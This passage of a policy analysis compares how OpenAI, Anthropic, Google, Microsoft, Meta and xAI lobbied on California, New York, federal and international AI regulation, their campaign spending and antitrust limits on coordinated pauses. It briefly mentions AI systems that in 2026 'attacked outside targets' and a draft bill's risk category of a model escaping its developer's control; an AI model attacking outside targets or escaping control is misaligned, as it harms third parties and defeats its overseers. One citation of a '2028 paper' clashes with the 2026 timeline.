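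SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, is milder. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and it gives legal protection to employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before he signed it, when a large developer's support could still have influenced the outcome. The company said it would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one.

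### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

OpenAI took a different approach to state regulation. On August 12, 2025, Chris Lehane wrote to Newsom asking California to bring its rules into line with those elsewhere. He proposed that the state treat a frontier developer as complying with its requirements if the developer had done either of two things:

1. signed a parallel framework such as the EU's Code of Practice;
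2. made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI, the government's AI testing office.

The first option scores a 2 because it would make one European standard count in both Europe and the United States. It resembles the mutual recognition that Google and Microsoft have proposed, except that here an American state would defer to a foreign regulator's rules. OpenAI was evidently willing to tell an American governor that the Code was good enough, which is better evidence that it could accept the Code than its signature alone.

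The second option weakens the proposal considerably because agreements with CAISI are voluntary, so a company could meet California's requirements without accepting any binding duty in Europe or America. OpenAI had also announced the month before that it intended to sign the Code. Under either option, California would have required little or nothing new from OpenAI.

Eleven weeks later, Lehane asked the White House to have CAISI guard against "burdensome international regulations". The two requests are compatible if OpenAI did not consider the Code burdensome. But he cited European rules as a reason for California to regulate less, while presenting foreign rules to Washington as a threat. Both requests would have left OpenAI with fewer separate obligations.

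California adopted a small part of the idea. Under SB 53, the state can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. The law has no similar provision for the EU Code.

### New York and federal preemption

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark criticized the June version as too broad and worried about its effect on smaller companies. When Hochul signed the law, Anthropic and OpenAI both said they supported it and repeated that they wanted federal legislation. That support is weak evidence of their views, because the companies could no longer stop the law and the changes had made it easier to accept.

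Preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state ones, need not reduce oversight. In a Bloomberg Government opinion piece, the lawyer Oliver Roberts describes two versions for frontier models. Congress could write its own standards and bar states from adding to them, which would replace many regulators with one. It could also bar states from regulating without writing any standards itself, which would leave developers with no binding American rules on frontier models, at least for a time.

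A company that asks for the first version can consistently support an international agency, since both would spare it from following dozens of different rules. The second version is harder to reconcile with a call for stronger oversight. In June 2025, Amodei opposed a similar proposal, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Congress was considering, and publicly argued for a federal transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

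| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Federal preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed, August 2024 | Asked for EU or federal commitments to count, August 2025 | Expressed support at signing, December 2025 | Requested, March and October 2025 |
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, July 2024; cautiously favorable, August 2024 | Endorsed, September 2025 | Clark critical, June 2025; company supportive at signing, December 2025 | Amodei opposed a moratorium without a federal standard, June 2025 |
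| Google | Objected, June 2024 | None found | None found | Requested, March 2025 |
| Microsoft | None found | None found | None found | Complained of conflicting rules, March 2025 |
| Meta | Objected, June 2024 | Called it a positive step after signing, September 2025 | None found | None found |
| xAI | Musk supported it in his own name, August 2024 | None found | None found | None found |

Some of these entries are press statements or social media posts rather than letters to lawmakers. Musk's post is the most surprising, because he supported the strictest of the three bills even though it would have applied to his company, xAI. But he wrote as an individual, and his post does not commit xAI to anything.

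### Two campaign networks

AI companies and their leaders also took opposite sides in the 2026 midterm elections. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The cryptocurrency industry's super PACs spent about twice as much, $170 million, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

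Leading the Future, the larger of the two main networks, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It planned to spend $125 million, according to Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) lists the network's priorities, including more public insight into AI companies, export controls on chips, and no preemption of state laws without a strong federal standard. The nonprofit at its center, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

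The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence that voters favored light regulation.

After that, both networks became more cautious. In late October, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of direct AI spending had gone to contested general election races. Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

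### Personal gifts and company gifts

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave Leading the Future $25 million in 2025. This is the large gift that campaign records and press reports describe in detail, but some accounts attribute it to his company. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs "backed by OpenAI", and Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) includes OpenAI among donors that together gave more than $180 million to political groups.

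*Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman said he was giving to the super PAC Leading the Future in a personal capacity. In June 2026, OpenAI said that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Ten days later, Brockman told staff that he felt terrible that the group kept reflecting on the company and that he had no plans to give more, although Leading the Future had announced another $25 million from him and his wife. In July, some OpenAI employees announced that they would together give over $200,000 to a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

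The distinction is fair but limited, because a company's president helps to run it and some OpenAI employees saw the gift as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation. The gift is reasonable evidence of Brockman's priorities in 2025, but grading it as an OpenAI filing would be unreasonable.

Anthropic donated $20 million of company money to Public First Action in February 2026, citing the dangers of misuse and of AI systems acting outside their users' control (Anthropic, 2026), and another $20 million in July. According to Anthropic (2026), both gifts were only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". Birnbaum's headline about money for candidates is therefore misleading. However, the restriction matters less than it may seem, because the nonprofit reportedly has ties to three super PACs (Axios, 2026) and $40 million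 for its other work could free up other donors' money for elections.

| Donor | Whose money | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Personal | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Anthropic | Company | Public First Action | $40 million, not for elections |
| Dario Amodei | Personal | Public First | $1 million |
| Anthropic employees | Personal | AnthroPAC | Up to $5,000 each per year |
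| OpenAI employees | Personal | Guardrails Alliance | More than $200,000 pledged |
| Meta | Company | Two super PACs | "Tens of millions" pledged |

AnthroPAC is a conventional committee that can donate directly to candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Issue One reported Meta's pledge in 2025. Meta set up its super PACs to help candidates in state elections who are friendly to AI development, so the company itself finances the campaign for lighter rules, unlike in OpenAI's case.

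Neither of the two main networks lists an international AI agreement among its reported aims. So a donor to Leading the Future might still want a global agency above the single national rulebook the network favors, and a donor to Public First might want strict American rules but no global agency. Brockman gave $25 million to the side that favors light regulation, then published a memo with Altman in November 2026 that called for limits on superintelligence.

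## Competing explanations for the differences

In their 2025 filings to the White House, OpenAI and Google asked for less international oversight than Altman and Hassabis had asked for in public. Anthropic asked for slightly more than Amodei had. Microsoft repeated its president's public proposal in a UN negotiation, and Meta's executives had made no public proposal. An explanation that treats all the companies alike therefore won't fit every one of them.

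Six explanations are worth testing, and more than one can apply to the same company. American antitrust law and the US government's hostility to global regulation also limit what the companies can usefully ask for.

### Public calls are cheap

An executive who calls for a world agency immediately gains something, such as a reputation for responsibility. The agency would burden the company only if governments created it. The call therefore benefits the company whenever the immediate gain is greater than the burden multiplied by how much the call raises the chance of an agency. If the call barely raises that chance, even a company that would hate to have inspectors benefits from making it, so the call is almost no evidence of how much an agency would burden the company. A filing is riskier because officials might adopt what it proposes. This explanation therefore predicts that executives will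 ask for more in public than their companies do in writing.

Anthropic and OpenAI stood to benefit from their public warnings. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, points to the money both companies could make from listing on the stock market and to their political goals before the midterm elections. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei was worried enough to call for a slowdown but not to delay his company's listing. Karpf also doubts that outside monitors would constrain Anthropic much, because bank supervisors, which Amodei cites as a precedent, are effective only when backed by serious government penalties.

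OpenAI and Google fit this explanation, but Anthropic doesn't, because it asked Congress for allied safety standards before Amodei did so in public. Anthropic and OpenAI have also put themselves at some disadvantage by delaying training. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen, and OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September. Those delays are evidence that the companies' worries about safety are real, but weaker evidence that they want international oversight, since a company can slow down by itself without wanting inspectors.

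### Whether companies keep their promises

If companies face no consequences for what they say in public, they should also be careless about promises they have already made. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They then looked for evidence of each in what the company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6 percent of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

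The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Meta scored 67, and xAI had not made the commitments. Companies did worst at showing that they protected their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent, which does not fit the companies' individual scores.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreements that let government testers examine their models.

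These scores measure disclosure, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it got no credit. Some indicators were also easy to meet. For example, companies that made no images or audio got full marks for labeling them. Within those limits, the frontier companies' record is better than we would expect if their promises were only talk, though no company had a perfect score.

None of the study's 30 indicators concerns international oversight. Altman's call for a world agency also isn't a promise, because he can't create one. The closest he could come to following through would be to have OpenAI ask officials for one. OpenAI has the best score in the study, but it didn't ask for such an agency in either of its 2025 filings to the White House.

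### Rules that burden rivals more

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a definition of "regulatory capture" as the process by which special interests affect what the state does. It argues that capture is most likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three are true of frontier AI. An international agency would have the same problem, since the companies that build the models would probably have to teach it how to test them.

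David Sacks, the Trump adviser who accused Amodei of regulatory capture in November, based his argument on fixed costs. An audit costs a small developer nearly as much as a large one, but the large one can spread the expense over far more revenue. Sacks wrote that big laboratories could absorb the costs and that the rules would not work for "small custom models". If he is right about the motive, Amodei's company should push for strict rules harder in its filings than in public, because only a government can impose those rules on competitors. The cheap-talk explanation predicts that it would push harder in public.

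The companies have replied in several ways:

- Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had always advocated well-considered regulation, even when this drew accusations of capture. An Anthropic spokesperson likewise told the Associated Press that the company had wanted regulation for several years. That is true, but a company can have a commercial motive for several years.
- OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to its pause in training and said that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". This is a better answer, because a company that stops its own training gives rivals time to catch up.
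- Amodei's June plan required tests only above a threshold of computing power, which would spare most of the small models Sacks was worried about. It is the strongest reply, provided that the threshold stays high.

VandeHei and Allen report a different answer from safety advocates, who say small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them. That is a reason to regulate small developers, but advocates who give it are conceding Sacks's point that regulation would burden those developers.

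The filings don't fit Sacks's accusation well. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google asked for voluntary testing, which creates no barrier for anyone. Anthropic's requests to tighten chip controls do burden its Chinese rivals, but Sacks was criticizing safety rules, not chip controls.

Companies can also capture regulation by keeping it weak, and that version fits the record better. In 2024 Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals too heavily, which is almost the opposite of Sacks's fear. Fifteen of the 17 described companies setting the policy agenda, 13 direct advocacy, 10 influence over academics, and 9 control of information. The interviews record informed opinion about the United States.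 They did not cover international bodies or measure how much influence any company has.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US government notices about AI, looking for one form of regulatory capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little sign that comments alone let companies capture regulators this way, but it did not cover private meetings, where a company can hand over a draft law.

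### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic did hand over a draft law. On October 16, 2026, Politico published the text of a federal AI safety bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of one of two outcomes:

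- more than $1 billion in damage;
- death or serious injury for more than 50 people.

The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would examine the companies and their models. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order, and the court would give no special weight to the judgment of the department or the evaluators. Evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the least bothersome audit. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53, which Anthropic had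 endorsed. Hashim praises its provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

The bill's cheap audits and high bar for blocking a model would help small developers as well as large ones, so it is poor evidence for Sacks's charge. It is better evidence that Anthropic wanted protection from its own government. Hashim reads it that way, describing Anthropic as the target of "a capricious executive branch."

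The bill also complicates Anthropic's record, because it gave the government a much narrower power to block releases than Amodei had proposed in June. Anthropic had asked for at least as much international oversight in writing as Amodei did in public. But it asked for less regulation in the United States, where a law had a realistic chance of passing, as the cheap-talk explanation predicts.

### Filings written for their readers

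A less cynical explanation is that companies tailor each filing to the officials who will read it. Officials can grant only certain requests, and are more likely to grant them to a company that shares their aims, so a competent policy team leaves out requests they can't or won't consider. If this is the main cause of the differences, we would expect the same company to ask different governments for different things at about the same time, and to say the most about international oversight where officials ask about it.

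In 2025, OpenAI told California that the EU's Code of Practice was sufficient but warned the White House about foreign rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that both OpenAI and Google echoed the administration's rhetoric about a race with China in their March 2025 filings. OpenAI wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri thinks companies use this argument because it frees them from oversight. But companies would also use the same words if they only wanted to please the administration, so the filings don't show which motive was at work.

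The evidence fits the second prediction less well. Google left out Hassabis's proposed monitoring body in its submission to the White House, even though the White House had invited ideas on international collaboration, and no company is known to have answered the UN's question about cooperation. If audience alone explained the differences, we would expect OpenAI to have sent the UN its idea for a global body.

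The US government made its position explicit on September 22, 2026, when President Trump told the UN that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. ABC News quotes his reason: "We're leading now over China by a lot and everyone else". All six frontier AI companies are American, so an agency that the United States refused to join could not inspect most of their work. The United States can also veto a binding resolution in the Security Council, where Altman and Amodei spoke on September 23.

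Trump's statement can't explain filings from 2025, though Vice President Vance had already made clear that February that the administration disliked AI safety regulation. The statement may help explain why Altman asked the Security Council only for common standards and incident reporting, when he had talked in New Delhi about something like the IAEA. If he had proposed such an agency only because it was unlikely to be created, he could have proposed it again, since Trump had just made it even less likely. His smaller request suggests that he was paying attention to his own government. Modest requests were still feasible, because the administration agreed that same week to set up a channel with China for handling AI incidents.

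### Policy staff and executives

The differences may arise because chief executives write essays about what they believe, while policy teams meet officials every week and learn what might pass. Their statements will diverge over time unless someone makes them match. If so, documents that an executive signs should resemble the executive's speeches, and documents that staff write alone should not.

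Anthropic's bill is the best-documented example. A company spokesperson said at first that the draft "represents the proposals" in the framework Anthropic published in June, and called them sensible policies for Congress to act on. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, then described the draft as a translation of those ideas for a few congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a post in which Cimino wrote that some ideas, such as Amodei's on pacing, were too new to be in policy language yet. Hashim reports that Cimino also conceded that the wording on state laws was imprecise. On December 7, Amodei said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes,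 2026).

The October account, that the draft represented company policy, is hard to reconcile with the December account, that its writers had exceeded their instructions. Amodei spoke more than seven weeks after the leak, when the bill had become an embarrassment and he had good reason to distance himself from it. But if he had not read his company's draft of the main law he was campaigning for, that would be a clear case of drift.

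A division between executives and staff can't explain the difference at OpenAI, because Lehane both signed its White House filings and told reporters that the company would support a global body. His views may have changed in the months between.

Google fits this explanation better than either of the other companies, because Hassabis does not run the parent company and no Google document found for this comparison contains his proposal for an IAEA-like body. Anthropic's White House accord counts against the explanation, because Amodei signed it himself and no international clause has been reported in it.

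### Changed positions

Some of the differences may arise only because the companies' filings are older than their leaders' public statements. AI systems became much more capable in 2026, and some attacked outside targets, so leaders who asked for little in 2025 could sincerely ask for more a year later. In that case, their companies' filings would eventually ask for more too.

Amodei has said that he changed his mind. In his September essay, he writes that a slowdown "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Cimino's remark about ideas too new for policy language is what one would expect if Anthropic's policy documents lagged behind Amodei's views. That lag also makes it misleading to compare the leaked bill, which grew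 out of the June framework, with the September essay as if Anthropic had written both at the same time.

Altman and Hassabis moved the other way. Both had called for international inspection or auditing by 2023, but by late 2026 both were asking for common standards or principles. Their international proposals became milder as the danger grew, while their domestic ones became stricter. Changing circumstances also can't explain the gaps in March 2025, because both men's latest proposals were still recent then.

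### Support that depends on rivals and China

A company can sincerely want limits and still refuse to accept them alone. The argument runs as follows:

1. A developer that slows down by itself loses its lead to someone else, who may be less careful.
2. If all the leading developers slow down together, and each can check on the others, nobody loses ground.
3. A careful developer should therefore support limits that cover its rivals, including those in China, and oppose limits that don't.

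In an essay from its research institute, Anthropic has said openly that it expects it would slow down or pause if others near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The pause would have to cover well-resourced laboratories in several countries. According to the essay, a lone pause would only "change who the front-runner is". Felstead also recalls that tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 open letter asking every laboratory to pause for six months, but no laboratory did.

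If competition with China explains the differences, filings should focus on staying ahead of China, and requests for joint limits should come later and with conditions. Anthropic's filings fit this pattern, as Chhabra's testimony and the company's 2028 paper show. In November, Amodei again rejected a complete pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The American law he proposes would still restrict Anthropic immediately, before China is bound. He attaches conditions only to a slowdown longer than the American lead.

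OpenAI's case is less clear because its 2025 compact left China out, while the body Lehane described in May 2026 would have included it. Google's filing has no such condition.

Critics dispute the premise about China in opposite ways. The newsletter *America First* argues that only the United States can currently produce a frontier model, so it could perhaps set the pace alone. If so, it has no need to wait for China. Abiri, writing in 2025, thought leads in AI were too short to rely on, and reported that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. In that case, slowing down by no more than the lead would gain very little time.

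AI Futures Project's earlier plan put an international agreement first, but its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with American regulation may be better in practice. A company that agreed could want a world agency and still leave it out of its US filings for years.

Conditional support is weak because it requires nothing of a company until the condition is met. Trump and Amodei both believe that America is ahead of China. Trump treats the lead as a reason to reject global rules, and Amodei wants to use some of it to improve safety. As long as Trump's view prevails, no one will find out whether Anthropic would accept the verified limits it describes.

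### What antitrust law prevents

AI companies that want to slow down together face a legal obstacle in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds whatever the justification. These include agreements between competitors to limit output, which a joint pause closely resembles.

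Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, described four ways to arrange a pause when a model shows dangerous abilities. Felstead assesses the legal risk of each type:

| Type of pause | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Collective | Developers agree to pause under set conditions | High; a court might condemn it automatically |
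| Shared auditor | Each developer hires the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Lower, but one company's failed test still restricts the others |
| Compulsory | The law requires tests and pauses | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Verification and penalties make a pause effective, but they would also prove in court that an agreement existed. Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more receptive to an argument based on catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers would still worry about years of litigation and triple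 damages.

Anthropic asked the government about the legal limits on safety coordination long before its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his slowdown essay. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reports that the company requested guidance on what the law allows in a 2024 submission to a Commerce Department agency. In September 2026, Amodei went further and asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss the pace of AI development.

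Sacks answered the next day, telling the companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "to agree not to build it". He also told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). From the political left, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

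On September 18, five days after Sacks wrote that, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs say most of the coordination happened on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with it. They also cite the employees' July letter. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

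The plaintiffs will need to prove that an agreement existed, and public praise for an essay is weak evidence of one. But the suit is a concrete example of the legal risk, and it weakens Sacks's suggestion that companies could simply agree among themselves.

Antitrust law explains much less about the filings. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or any agency for regulation. American courts have long protected such requests, even when competitors make them together. OpenAI and Google could therefore have asked the White House for an international agency in 2025 without legal risk. Antitrust law even gives companies a reason to ask for more binding oversight, since a statutory limit is the safest way for them to slow down together.

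### Which explanations fit which company

| Company | What needs explaining | Good fit | Poor fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Asked the White House for less than Altman did in public | Written for the reader; cheap public calls | Staff against executives; changed positions |
| Google | Weakened Hassabis's proposal in the United States and Europe | Separate roles of Google and Hassabis; preference for light rules | Changed positions |
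| Anthropic | Asked for as much or more internationally, but less than Amodei in its draft US bill | Conditional support; changed positions | Cheap public calls, except for the bill |
| Microsoft | Repeated Smith's idea at the UN; press summaries of its 2025 US filing omit it | Written for the reader, tentatively | Cheap public calls |
| Meta | No gap | None needed | – |
| xAI | No US filing found | Impossible to test | – |

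Some explanations can't yet be told apart because they predict the same behavior. Executives whose support for global governance is insincere and executives whose support depends on China joining would both praise it in public and take no action while China stays outside any agreement. A company that wants weak rules and a company that is telling a deregulating government what it wants to hear would both ask Washington for voluntary rules. Anthropic's bill could reflect a policy team acting alone, a delay in catching up with Amodei's new views, or a company protecting itself.

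Better evidence may arrive within a year or so:

- **Terms for verification.** A company that sincerely wants limits on itself and China should be able to name the inspections it would accept in its own data centers. One that never gets that specific looks more like a case of cheap talk.
- **The UN's records.** If the full set of inputs to the Global Dialogue turned out to include a proposal for an agency from OpenAI, the audience would explain most of its silence in Washington. If OpenAI sent nothing in 2026 and sends nothing before the New York session in May 2027, that explanation becomes hard to defend.
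- **The next draft bill.** Cimino suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the criticism. If Anthropic's next text for Congress includes speed limits and a realistic power to block releases, the October draft was probably just out of date. If those are missing again, self-protection is more likely.
- **Signatures.** A filing that Altman, Amodei or Hassabis signed personally would test whether staff are responsible for the omissions.
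- **Rules that cost the leaders most.** Support for inspection fees that rise with computing power, or for duties that apply only to the largest developers, would be difficult to reconcile with Sacks's charge.
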